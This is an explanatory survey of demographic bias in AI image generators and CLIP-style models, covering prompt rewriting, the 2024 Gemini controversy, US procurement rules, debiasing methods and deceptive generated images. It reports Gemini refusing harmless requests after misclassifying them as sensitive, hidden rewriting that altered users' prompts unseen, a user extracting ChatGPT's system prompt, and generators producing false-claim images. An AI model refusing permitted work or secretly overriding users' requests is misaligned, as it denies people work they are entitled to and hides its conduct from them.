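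Labels did matter when Glickman and Sharot had a program give advice. In their test with sad and happy faces, participants gave an answer, saw another one, and could then change their minds. When the two answers differed, participants switched 33% of the time if they believed the other answer came from an AI system, but 17% of the time if they believed the same system was a person. People may consider how competent an adviser is, but not do the same with a picture that merely serves as an example.

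### Outside the laboratory

None of these experiments followed people's beliefs about occupations for more than a few days, and Glickman and Sharot say they don't know how long the effect they found lasts. It could fade within an hour, or build up in someone who sees such pictures every day. The benefit of diverse pictures might fade just as quickly.

The experiments also presented pictures in a concentrated form. On a news site or in a social media feed, a generated picture of a financial manager appears among photographs of real ones, and people also meet men and women in various jobs, which could dilute the effect. But viewers outside an experiment have less reason to be on their guard.

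The direction of the effect may also depend on the generator. The images of financial managers came from a single model released in 2022, and some newer models produce mostly images of women when the prompt doesn't specify a gender.

The largest gap in the evidence is whether effects on people's ratings carry over to their actions. Participants who move a slider or pick a stranger's face have nothing at stake, whereas a recruiter also reads a CV, and a student choosing a career also considers grades and the views of parents and teachers. To find out whether generated pictures affect such decisions, researchers would have to vary what people see over months and then record what they do, such as which applicants they invite to an interview.

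## Prompt rewriting and the dispute over Gemini in 2024

AlDahoul and colleagues' experiment suggests that seeing more varied pictures can reduce viewers' bias, at least shortly afterwards. A company can cheaply vary the pictures its generator produces by changing a user's request before it reaches the generator, which is known as prompt rewriting.

### Adding words to a request

Suppose a user types "a photo of a firefighter". A program checks whether the request describes a person and whether it already gives a gender or race. If it gives neither, the program inserts words, so the generator receives, for example, "a photo of a South Asian woman firefighter". The user may see the picture but not the changed prompt.

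Prompt rewriting doesn't change the generator, whose images usually match the added words, as Stable Diffusion's did in Seshadri and colleagues' study. If a program adds "woman" to half the firefighter requests and "man" to the rest, the images will therefore show about as many women as men, whatever the generator would have drawn by default. The company thus directly controls the proportions and has to decide what they should be.

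An ordinary program can draw the words at random from a list, which gives exact shares but ignores the rest of the request. A chat model can write a fuller description by following the company's standing instructions, known as a system prompt. It may recognize that a request is about medieval Japan, but it follows instructions about probabilities only loosely.

### From DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3

In July 2022 OpenAI announced a change to DALL-E 2 intended to make its pictures reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. The change applied whenever a prompt described a person without giving a race or gender. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that users in an internal evaluation were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

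That figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate. A rise from 1% of users to 12% would fit it, as would one from 8% to 96%. It also doesn't show that the pictures matched the world's population. About three in five people live in Asia, so a set of firefighter pictures that matched would show mostly Asian people.

OpenAI said only that the technique worked "at the system level". Some users concluded that it was changing their prompts. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) cites a forum post from that month by someone whose storyboard characters changed ethnicity from one picture to the next.

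OpenAI was more open about DALL-E 3 in 2023. ChatGPT expanded vague requests into detailed ones before sending them to the generator. It also removed famous names. In a request for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele in Hawaii, it replaced his name with "a political leader". In an early trial, the people in the pictures mostly looked white, young and female, so OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions to make it describe more varied people.

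OpenAI scored several versions of its prompt rewriting on how well the rewritten prompts followed its guidelines, using a scale meaningful only for comparison. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the revised ones 64.0. When a second language model rewrote the prompt again, the score rose to 75.3 or 77.1, depending on the model. OpenAI launched with only the revised instructions, forgoing most of the improvement to keep the system simpler and faster.

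Prompt rewriting sometimes added people the user had not asked for. In a scene about tiny potato kings, ChatGPT put a middle-aged Filipino man and a freckled young white woman among the potato citizens. In another test, adding "Japanese" to a description of an old man in a park changed both the man and the park. OpenAI conceded that its mix of people might not match any particular culture or region.

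In December 2023 the philosopher Derek Leben got ChatGPT to repeat its instructions. *How ChatGPT has Been Prompted to Respect Safety, Fairness, and Copyright* (Conitzer and Leben, 2024) quotes a rule to give each person a gender and a "descent", and to use all descents "with EQUAL probability". The examples were Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White. Following this list literally would make a third of people white, because it includes both Caucasian and White, and nobody East Asian. The rule also called for choices "grounded in reality", which often conflicts with equal probabilities.

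A chatbot can misquote its own instructions, but there is some corroboration. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* also describes a complex set of rules meant partly to prevent discriminatory images. Popular AI cites a January 2024 forum post by a developer who had asked for a child named Kate cooking with friends. The rewritten prompt gave the children five ancestries, all on Leben's list.

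Conitzer and Leben report that the rule had disappeared from ChatGPT's instructions a month after Leben found it, with obvious effects on pictures of scientists and basketball players. They don't know why OpenAI removed it. The uproar over Gemini came after the removal, so it can't have been the reason.

### Gemini in February 2024

Google added image generation to its Gemini app at the start of February 2024, using the Imagen 2 model. About three weeks later, users began sharing generated pictures with obvious historical errors. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) mentions pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. Users also complained that Gemini seemed to refuse requests for pictures of white people.

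Google stopped Gemini from generating people on 22 February 2024. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* that critics including Elon Musk were calling the company "woke". Musk also accused Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming", according to Eastern Mirror (2024), and an Indian minister raised a possible breach of the country's IT laws.

The next day, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, for example, probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and it refused some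 harmless requests after misclassifying them as sensitive. Raghavan said that Gemini should have followed explicit requests such as "a white veterinarian with a dog" and depicted particular cultures and periods accurately.

Google restored image generation of people in stages. In late August 2024, it began offering the feature to paying subscribers, in English, with a newer model, Imagen 3. By January 2026, developers could generate images of people with a Google model, as the audit in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* did.

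### The part that failed

Google attributed the errors in the historical pictures to the decision about when to vary the people shown. Imagen 2 may have drawn exactly what its prompts described. A request for "a German soldier in 1943" contains no word for race, so a program that looks only for such words would treat race as unspecified and add a word for it. A human reader would know the soldier's race in nearly every case from the date and the army.

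As described, OpenAI's 2022 rule had the same weakness, since it applied to any prompt that didn't state race or gender. It is uncertain whether Gemini's failure arose in the same way, because Raghavan wrote of "tuning" and did not say whether the system added words to requests. Google could instead have trained the model to vary the people it depicted, which would have produced similar pictures.

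A system can vary the people it draws too much without refusing any prompts, so the refusals need a separate explanation. Raghavan attributes them to a growing caution about sensitive subjects. Correcting the historical pictures would therefore not have made Gemini fulfil the request for a white veterinarian.

### Four possible targets

Even a system that recognises historical context has to choose whom to draw when a prompt doesn't specify. Conitzer and Leben use American doctors to show how much the possible choices differ. If a generator showed the five racial groups of the US census equally often, 20% of its doctors would be Black. The share would be about 14% if it matched the US population and 6% if it matched the medical profession. Without correction, the share could be below 6% if Black doctors are rarer in the training images than in the profession.

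An advantage of equal shares is that no group is rare in the pictures merely because employers or schools once kept it out. AlDahoul and colleagues' finding about inclusive faces gives this some support. But the shares depend on who lists the groups. OpenAI's instructions, for example, listed white people twice. A group that makes up 1% of a country could also make up a fifth of the people in pictures of that country.

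Matching real-world demographic shares is easier to defend to a sceptic, because anyone can check the shares against published statistics and the images don't mislead viewers about who does a job. But those statistics also reflect past exclusion, and someone still has to choose whether to match the makeup of the profession, the country or the world.

Fidelity to context makes sense for a picture set in a known time and place, because a schoolchild may take the picture as fact. But many prompts have no context, and a system that guesses one may reproduce the stereotypes that rewriting was meant to correct. Some users also want to depart from history, for instance to illustrate a play with a mixed cast.

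The user's wishes arguably deserve the most weight, since the user knows what the picture is for. The objection is that users who don't specify race or gender have expressed no wish about them, so the system still needs a default.

The table applies the four targets to three prompts.

| Target | "a nurse" | "a US senator in 1880" | "a person", typed in Lagos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Half men | Half women, though no woman sat in the Senate until 1922 | A fifth Black, with five groups |
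| Real-world shares | Nearly nine in ten women, going by American nurses | 75 white men and one Black man in 76, going by the Senate of 1880 | Nearly all Black, going by Nigeria; perhaps a sixth, going by the world |
| Fidelity to context | No guidance | A man, nearly always white | Black, if the user's location counts as context |
| User's stated wish | None stated | Role and date only | None stated |

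The senator is the easiest case. Showing groups in equal shares, or in proportion to today's population, would give an absurd result. But it would also be wrong to show every senator of the period as white. Blanche Bruce of Mississippi, who had been born into slavery, served from 1875 to 1881, so a single picture of a Black senator could be accurate even though a set showing mostly Black senators would not be.

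For the user in Lagos, the problem is which information the system may use. The prompt does not mention Nigeria, so the system would have to rely on the account settings or the internet address, and the user might be designing a poster for a client in Japan. The user's location still seems a better guide than a worldwide default. Using it would certainly be better than drawing mostly white people, as Google's and OpenAI's models did for such prompts in the 2026 audit.

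Reasonable people will continue to disagree about what a prompt for a nurse should produce. The prompt has no date or place to settle the question, and if the images match the workforce, men, who are already rare in nursing, will stay rare in pictures of it. Following the user's stated wishes first and context second would have prevented the errors that embarrassed Google, but it would not resolve this disagreement.

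### Who should choose

Conitzer and Leben think that if a company corrects its pictures at all, the best targets are the qualified workforce, which represents the world as it is, and the whole population, which represents the world as it ought to be. They don't choose between the two. They allow that someone could defend equal shares as compensation for past injustice, and they mention the argument for having no corrective instructions, so that everyone can see how biased the training data is. They recommend most firmly that companies be open about their instructions, so that outsiders can find mistakes and companies can show one another that they aren't cutting corners.

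Critics on the American right regard the practice as political manipulation. Their best argument is that a company that secretly changes a request replaces the user's view of society with its own, and that the historical pictures also misinformed people. This is a good argument against hidden rewriting but a weaker one for leaving the model alone, because an unmodified generator also has a slant, learned from its training data. The Gemini episode doesn't show that Google intended to falsify history. Google deliberately tuned for variety, but by Raghavan's account it wanted historical requests answered accurately and failed to exempt them from this tuning.

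A third approach is to let users decide. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it expected to refine its method partly by helping people customise how ChatGPT worked with DALL-E 3. A system could also ask a question before drawing, or offer several pictures showing different people. Repeated questions would annoy someone who wants a quick illustration, and several pictures can't represent every group, so the company would still choose which ones to show. Saved preferences would avoid the repeated questions, but many people never change their settings.

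Popular AI summarises an experiment in which 1,891 participants wrote prompts to reproduce a target picture. Automatic rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2, evidence that it can get in users' way. The task rewarded precision, so the result doesn't apply to users who have only a vague idea of the picture they want, and the experiment didn't isolate the effect of demographic words. Still, the result supports letting users switch rewriting off.

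### The executive order of July 2025

The Gemini pictures were still a political issue in the United States more than a year later. On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order on AI systems that the federal government buys. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," Trump said that day, as Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025) reported.

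The text, which appears in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), cites a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, and "another" that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people in pictures. It names neither model, but both descriptions fit press accounts of Gemini. The headline of Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* was about the same refusals.

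Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" covers historical accuracy and honesty about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an ideology and counts the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as part of it.

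Neutrality has an exception for judgments that the user has prompted or can readily see, and a company may meet the transparency requirement by disclosing its system prompt. A published instruction to vary the people in pictures might therefore be acceptable where a hidden one was not. A false picture of the Founding Fathers would still conflict with truth-seeking, even if the company had disclosed the instruction.

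The order's leading example is about pictures, but the order defines a language model as a model that generates text responses. It therefore covers a chat assistant that also generates images, but apparently not a separate image generator. The White House budget office later told agencies, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), to apply the guidance to the paperwork for image tools "where practicable".

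Vought, the office's director, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Every seller of a language model has to supply an acceptable-use policy, a model card or similar summary, user guides and a way to report bad answers. Agencies may ask for system prompts too, but only as part of an optional, stricter level of disclosure. The memo lapses after two years unless the office extends it.

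The contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires that default answers not favour a party, ideology or viewpoint unless the user asks for a particular perspective. The contractor must disclose important system prompts on request and test for "ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias", partly with pairs of matched prompts. A department that took the word "demographic" seriously might object both to a secret rule for diversity and to a generator that drew nearly everyone white.

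The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, wrote a stricter draft. According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), the June 2026 version required contractors to "ensure" compliance, while an earlier version asked only for commercial efforts. The June version no longer named DEI as its example of dogma, but it listed system prompts among the ways of introducing bias. The government could test a model without warning and keep its testing methods secret unless it acted on the results.

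Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of the draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA adopted some of the public comments, then issued its rules on 1 October without waiting for formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The rules took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). On 20 October the Pentagon issued model contract language that its branches can adapt, though compliance with the White House directives is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

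Trump's order, Vought's memo and the Energy Department's clause do not specify who should appear in a picture of a nurse. A contractor could reasonably argue for matching the nursing workforce, matching the general population, or leaving the model as it is. The safest course is probably to intervene less and disclose any remaining intervention.

### What the companies disclose

OpenAI now shows developers some of its prompt rewriting. Its Responses API, a service for building products on its models, automatically revises image prompts and returns the new text in a field named "revised_prompt", according to documentation that Popular AI cites. A developer can see whether "a nurse" has become "a young Hispanic man working as a nurse", but the field doesn't include the instructions behind the change. People using a finished app may never see the revised prompt.

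OpenAI described its general policy in the March 2025 system card for the GPT-4o image generator. The company wanted images to show a broader range of people than the most common demographics, but acknowledged that the results might not suit a particular culture or place. The policy gave priority to users' explicit instructions.

Google has been less specific. In 2024, Raghavan explained what had gone wrong but published neither Gemini's instructions nor any examples of rewritten prompts. When Gemini began generating pictures of people again, users therefore could not tell how Google had fixed the problem.

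Seeing the rewritten prompt would not fully answer the question for either company, because a developer can also change the people a model draws by training it further, which adds no words to the prompt.

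## Methods for reducing demographic bias

Prompt rewriting changes the request but not the model. Researchers have also tried to remove the model's learned associations by altering embeddings, training data or how a generator produces images. Most methods for CLIP change only the text embeddings, so a search service can keep the image embeddings it has already stored.

### Taking gender out of a text embedding

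Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, treat gender as a set of directions among the embeddings. Their method, known as Bias Prompts, embeds phrases such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female" and makes these embeddings the columns of a matrix A. It then multiplies every text embedding z by

P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. The product P₀z is what remains of z after the removal of everything that lies along A's columns. With a single column a of length 1, the formula becomes P₀z = z − (a·z)a. If "doctor" had the embedding (0.3, 0.8, 0.5) and the gender direction were (1, 0, 0), the result would be (0, 0.8, 0.5).

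A few phrases capture gender only roughly, and plain projection did little good. In the hair-colour test, it lowered a large CLIP model's accuracy on its worst group from 72.8% to 71.1%. Chuang and colleagues therefore added a calibration step. It uses pairs of captions that should match once gender is gone, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", and finds the matrix P that minimises

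‖P − P₀‖² + (λ/|S|) Σ ‖Pzᵢ − Pzⱼ‖²

S is the set of pairs, and zᵢ and zⱼ are the two embeddings in a pair. The first term keeps P close to the plain projection, the second pulls the two captions together, and λ sets the balance. The solution is an exact formula, so the method needs no training and no labelled pictures:

P* = P₀ [I + (λ/|S|) Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ]⁻¹

The term in brackets shrinks the differences between paired embeddings. For a single pair whose embeddings are 0.1 apart, with λ set to 1,000 as in the CLIP experiments, the difference shrinks to 1/(1 + 1,000 × 0.1²), or about 9% of its original size. Calibration raised accuracy on the worst-performing group to 76.1%.

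The researchers also searched FairFace with neutral queries, such as "a photo of a smart person", and measured the skew of the first 1,000 results with MaxSkew@k. Gender skew fell from 0.206 to 0.102 in a small CLIP model but only from 0.206 to 0.200 in a large one. Race skew fell more in the large model, from 0.768 to 0.461, than in the small one, from 0.743 to 0.638.

### Learned tokens and neutral captions

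*A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (Berg, Hall and colleagues, 2022) presents Prompt Array, a method that puts two extra tokens in front of each query. Tokens are the units of text that a model processes, usually words or parts of words, but these two are lists of numbers that match no word. CLIP scores FairFace portraits against queries such as "a photo of a smart person", and a small second network, the adversary, learns to predict each person's gender from the scores alone. Training alternates between improving the adversary and changing the tokens so that the adversary fails.

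Tokens that gave every picture the same score would defeat the adversary, but they would also ruin the search. Berg and colleagues therefore trained the tokens to minimise

λ × contrastive loss − adversary's loss

where the contrastive loss is the one that trained CLIP, computed on ordinary captioned photographs. Without it, gender skew fell from 0.233 to 0.073, but the share of captions for which CLIP found the right picture among its first five results dropped from 85.9% to 64.2%. With it, skew fell to 0.113 and the search found the right picture for 88.5%. On average, the more common gender went from about 63% of the first 1,000 results to about 56%.

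Retraining CLIP's text encoder against the adversary, without the contrastive loss, made gender bias worse. Skew rose to 0.69, which means that nearly all of the first 1,000 results showed one gender.

Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SANER*, wanted to correct only texts that don't mention a gender. Their program takes a caption such as "A woman is eating salad" and writes a neutral version ("A person is eating salad") and one version for each gender. A small network then adjusts the neutral version's embedding until it is equally similar to the others. If s(g) is its cosine similarity to the version for group g, s̄ is the average and G is the number of groups, the loss for one caption is the standard deviation

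√[ (1/G) Σ (s(g) − s̄)² ]

If the neutral caption has a similarity of 0.94 to the "man" version and 0.90 to the "woman" version, the loss is 0.02, and it reaches 0 when the two similarities are equal. Other loss terms keep the embeddings of the original captions, including those that name a gender, close to what they were. The program creates the versions itself, so nobody has to label the people in the training pictures.

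Hirota and colleagues compared the three methods on FairFace searches. The table gives the gender skew of the first 1,000 results.

| Method | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.229 | 0.337 | 0.195 |
| Prompt Array | 0.123 | 0.299 | 0.200 |
| Projection | 0.154 | 0.374 | 0.150 |
| SANER | 0.089 | 0.145 | 0.077 |

Prompt Array reduced bias only slightly for occupations and not at all for activities, possibly because it was trained on only ten adjectives, whereas SANER was trained on 170,624 varied captions.

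### Rebalancing the training data

If a model learns stereotypes from captions, one remedy is to change the captions' statistics and retrain it. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this at Google DeepMind in *CLIP the Bias*, training more than 150 models, most of them on a billion image-text pairs. Their algorithm weights each pair and samples accordingly, so that men and women appear equally often and no occupation appears with one gender more often than the other. It kept about 90% of the pairs.

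Balancing the training data worked well against a model's general tendency to favour "man" or "woman" for pictures that show no evidence of either. Using balanced data for just the last tenth of training had a large effect. The links between gender and occupation were harder to reduce. They weakened gradually the longer the model trained on balanced data, whether that data came first or last.

A model can also relearn a link indirectly. If cockpits look like machines, and other captions connect machines with men, the model may still associate pilots with men. The researchers tried to prevent this by also balancing words like "computer" and "briefcase". This reduced the general tendency further but left the occupational links worse than simple balancing did, probably because the algorithm couldn't satisfy so many conditions at once.

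Balancing also removed some pictures of people, which improved object recognition but made searches by caption less accurate. Both recognition and search improved when the researchers used a newer type of model, SigLIP, and discarded pairs whose text and picture matched poorly. This kind of filter lowered the share of women in Hong and colleagues' study, so the filtered data may need balancing too.

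In a final test, the SigLIP model had to match an occupation, such as nurse, to an image of either a man or a woman. For the most unequal occupation, balancing reduced the gap between how often the model chose each gender from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on FairFace, so it still chose one gender about 65% of the time. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but is "insufficient" without other methods.

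### Smaller gaps and more insults

Al Sahili and colleagues also tested the text methods on crime labels, again reporting both skew and the harm rate. Their skew measure, Max Skew, takes the larger of the two relative differences between a pair of groups, so rates of 12% and 8% give 0.50 rather than 0.33. Max Skew differs from MaxSkew@k, which applies to searches. The table shows some of their results on FairFace. OpenCLIP here is the small model trained on 400 million LAION pairs.

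| Model | Method | Gender skew | Race skew | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, small (ViT-B/32) | None | 1.19 | 1.81 | 8% |
| | Bias Prompts | 0.11 | 2.95 | 28% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, large (ViT-L/14) | None | 0.23 | 5.28 | 13% |
| | Bias Prompts | 1.09 | 0.98 | 30% |
| OpenCLIP, small | None | 0.45 | 1.64 | 6% |
| | Bias Prompts | 0.47 | 1.75 | 14% |
| | Prompt Array | 0.71 | 1.51 | 6% |
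| | SANER | 0.21 | 1.49 | 10% |

Bias Prompts greatly reduced gender skew on OpenAI's small model, but the share of faces given a crime label rose from 8% to 28%. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, these figures imply that the model first gave the label to about 5% of one gender and 11% of the other, and afterwards to about 27% and 30%. The relative gap nearly closed because both rates rose, the lower one more than fivefold. The gap between racial groups widened.

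Bias Prompts raised the harm rate for crime in all 12 combinations of model and image dataset that Al Sahili and colleagues tested.

The harmless labels may be part of the reason. In OpenAI's 2021 test, these labels combined a race and a gender, as in "white man". If Al Sahili and colleagues used similar ones, removing gender from "white man" would make it fit a face much less well, while "thief" would change little. This can't be the whole explanation, because labels for a lack of drive also rose, from 15% of faces to 63%, even though those captions name no gender. The lack-of-drive figures may be unreliable, however, since the published table repeats several of them exactly for different models.

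Prompt Array left the harm rate roughly unchanged, but in Berg and colleagues' own test it cut the share of White faces given crime labels from 26.9% to 14.9%, and the share of Black faces from 3.0% to 1.7%. OpenAI's original figures may not apply as well to other prompt wordings. In the same test, unmodified CLIP with the plain template "a photo of a ..." gave a non-human label to 0.2% of Black faces, compared with the 14.4% OpenAI reported.

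Al Sahili and colleagues tried Prompt Array and SANER only on OpenCLIP, saying that OpenAI's weights are closed. But anyone can download those weights, and the developers of both methods had used them. It is therefore still unknown how the three methods compare by harm rate on OpenAI's model.

The choice of measure also depends on the purpose. Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision*, distinguish impartial decisions from diverse results. If a collection has 80 pictures of male doctors and 20 of female doctors, an impartial search for ten pictures returns the same fraction of each group, eight men and two women. A diverse search returns five of each, so one search cannot be both impartial and diverse.

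Another method, fair PCA, projects embeddings to make them uncorrelated with gender or race while preserving as much other information as possible. Ali and colleagues found that it worked well on most tasks across ten datasets, with little loss of accuracy, but the best method varied with the task.

### Correcting image generators

A corrected text encoder can replace the original in a generator such as Stable Diffusion 2.1, but the gains have been modest. Chuang and colleagues had people label pictures of 20 professions not used in the calibration. On average, the more common gender's share fell from 83% to 76%. In Hirota and colleagues' test on other occupations, SANER lowered this share from 86% to 78%, and projection lowered it to 83%.

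Fair Diffusion, which Felix Friedrich and colleagues introduced in 2023, acts while the generator removes noise. In simplified form, it adds another push to each step:

new prediction = guided prediction + s × (prediction for "woman" − prediction for "man")

A positive s pushes the picture towards a woman and a negative s towards a man. Choosing the sign at random for each picture gives roughly the desired shares. The system uses a prepared table to look up which occupations to correct, so it has trouble with any that are missing, as Chuang and colleagues point out.

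Xudong Shen and colleagues train a small set of weights added to the model, so that the mix of people in generated pictures comes closer to a chosen mix. This training happens once, whereas Fair Diffusion slows down every picture. Rohit Gandikota and colleagues calculate new weights directly instead of training them. They edit the cross-attention layers, where words influence the picture, so that "doctor" no longer produces mostly men, and try to leave other concepts unchanged.

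Smith and colleagues warn that researchers often judge such methods with measures they chose themselves, which can hide damage those measures don't capture. They want a common test that covers bias, image quality, fidelity to the prompt, performance on new concepts, and side effects. Until such a test exists, these three approaches can't be reliably ranked.

### Women still posing

An image generator can produce equal numbers of men and women and still show only the men working. In November 2026, Chakraborty and colleagues tested whether Fair Diffusion could correct this. To help it, they supplied the visual details in which their audit had found differences, but the images still mostly showed women posing rather than working.

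The researchers measured the role-specific gap, the extra difference between men and women in posture, gaze, activity and tools that appears when a prompt names a job. The table shows how much of this gap remained under Fair Diffusion and under their own method, early averaging (Early Attribute Marginalization).

| Generator | Gap left by Fair Diffusion | Gap left by early averaging | Requested gender shown with early averaging |
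|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 129% | 38% | 95.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 71% | 28% | 99.9% |
| FLUX.1 | 105% | 42% | 98.6% |
| PixArt-Σ | 88% | 40% | 100.0% |

A figure above 100% means that the differences grew. Fair Diffusion reversed some of them, so that a man posed where a woman had posed before. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, a score in which opposite differences cancel out fell from 0.42 to 0.02, so by that measure the method would have looked almost completely successful.

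Fair Diffusion also needed three to five times the usual computation. On FLUX.1, the share of pictures that recognisably showed the requested occupation fell from 81.1% to 72.0%.

Early averaging exploits the order in which a picture forms. The generators settled most of the layout in roughly the first 10% to 25% of the steps. For a request such as "a woman working as a firefighter", the program therefore starts with

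prediction = ½ (prediction for "man" + prediction for "woman")

and switches to the actual request after a set number of steps, such as 6 of 28 for FLUX.1. Both versions of the firefighter then start from a shared layout. Starting with the man's prompt alone would also share the layout, but on three of the four generators the requested woman or man then appeared in only 50% to 81% of pictures.

The method increases computation by about 20% and hardly affects image quality. It increased how often women appeared at work by 3.4 to 10.2 percentage points and reduced how often men did by 2.2 to 5.8 points, so most of the improvement came from showing more women working. The remaining gap could be due to chance on Stable Diffusion 2.0, but it is larger than chance would likely produce on the other three models.

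Differences in details that form late in the process mostly remained. Differences in expression and clothing shrank by only 13% to 28%, and women still looked younger than men, though the age gap narrowed by 29% to 40%. Women wore jewellery slightly more often than before.

### Several groups, explicit requests and other models

Reducing one bias can increase another, as the race skew of OpenAI's small model shows, but it can also reduce another. When Berg and colleagues trained their tokens on gender alone, race skew in search results fell by 40%. Hirota and colleagues suggest handling combinations of traits by writing captions for young women, old women, young men and old men, but they tested gender, age and race only separately. Shen and colleagues adjusted all three at once, balancing gender and race together while setting age to 75% young and 25% old. Early averaging could include more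 groups, but its developers tried it only with men and women.

The methods differ sharply when the prompt specifies a gender. When Hirota and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a "female" worker in various jobs, only 58% of the pictures showed a woman after projection, compared with 100% for SANER and for the unmodified generator. For "male" workers, 79% showed a man after projection. However, they describe the plain projection, which Chuang and colleagues had dropped for image generation. Chuang and colleagues kept only the calibration because they wanted to balance gender rather than erase it. Rebalancing the training data did not significantly change how well CLIP recognised gender.

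A request can also imply a gender without naming one. Berg and colleagues give the example of a "19th century dockworker", which is accurately associated with men. SANER treats any text without a gendered word as neutral, so it could repeat the mistake behind the historical pictures of 2024.

None of the methods works on every model. Learned tokens and SANER's small network work only with the text encoder they were trained with. The projection formula can be applied to any CLIP model, but on OpenAI's large model it raised gender skew from 0.23 to 1.09. Early averaging worked on four generators of three designs, but it needs a separate switching point for each and access to the denoising steps, which autoregressive generators such as GPT-4o's do not have. People who use a company's generator through its website cannot apply any of these methods and can only reword their prompts.

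### Alternatives to correcting the model

Some tasks are wrong even if a model performs them equally across groups. A system that labelled every group criminal equally often would still be inferring criminality from faces. Berg and colleagues write that there may be no appropriate use for software that rates faces for criminality or homosexuality. Ali and colleagues raise the same doubt about identifying hard workers from CV photographs. For such tasks, the only remedy that addresses the harm is not to build or deploy the system. This sacrifices no accuracy, because the picture does not contain a correct answer.

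For other uses, Berg and colleagues favour ethical data collection and attention to fairness from the start of training, and see their own method as a fallback for people who can't retrain the model. Ethical collection includes getting consent. They mistakenly recommend FairFace as a synthetic collection that avoids using people's faces without permission, but its pictures are real photographs from Flickr. Asking everyone in billions of web images for consent is hardly feasible, but it can be done for test sets of a few thousand portraits, as the Chicago Face Database shows.

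Berg and colleagues call on developers to publish measurements of their models' weaknesses. Smith and colleagues add that a measurement can't support a claim of fairness unless the developer has said in advance what would count as failure. One study they cite used a band of five percentage points around American workforce figures, and only 8 of 43 occupations fell within it. They also object that researchers seldom justify their choice of target, whether it is equal shares or the makeup of the real workforce.

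Bias Prompts on OpenAI's small model would still have met a published limit on skew if that limit covered only gender. The documentation would need limits for each group and for the harm rate, checked on the finished product with the labels or prompts its users will enter.

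## Deceptive and hateful images

Debiasing is meant for images that mislead by accident, but some users mislead people deliberately. Besides making sexual images, they use generated images to defraud people, spread false news and stir up hatred of groups.

### What some fakes achieved

On the night of 3 December 2025, after a small earthquake in north-west England, a picture circulated online that seemed to show serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the track, stopped trains while staff inspected the bridge, which they found intact. BBC News reported that the picture was probably AI-generated and that the hoax delayed 32 trains. Even a briefly believable picture could disrupt service, because Network Rail had to act on even a small chance that the damage was real.

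A French woman lost €830,000 to swindlers posing as the actor Brad Pitt, in a case that became public in January 2025. They sent her faked pictures of Pitt in a hospital bed when they asked for money to pay for his treatment. Many people who later saw the pictures found them crude. The swindlers had also been writing to her for more than a year, so the pictures alone can't explain the loss.

Many political fakes have no known effect. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of AI labels, lists several that fact-checkers debunked in February 2025. One seemed to show an armed ambush at a British hospital, and another showed Mexico's president in a "Make America Mexicana Again" hat. A fact check shows that a picture is false, but not how many people believed it.

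Fakes can also mislead the chatbots that people use to check them. In a trial by the British charity Full Fact, most of the chatbots tested said a generated picture of an aeroplane window was real. The picture supposedly came from a Ryanair flight on which a passenger nearly went out through a window. Other chatbots wrongly said certain pictures and footage came from Iran or Israel. Some gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles.

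### Asking for a false picture

In *False Claims, Credible Images*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often image generators comply when a user asks for a false claim in a believable form. They collected 1,000 claims on subjects such as elections, crime and health, and five people checked that each was false. The researchers requested every claim in ten formats, including a newspaper page, a television broadcast, a phone alert and an official document. They also asked each system whether the claims were true.

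| Generator | Claims recognised as false | Requests that produced the false picture |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 | 100% | 77% |
| Google's Nano Banana 2 | 100% | 56% |
| xAI's Grok Imagen 2.0 | 58% | 89% |
| ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Flash | 46% | 73% |

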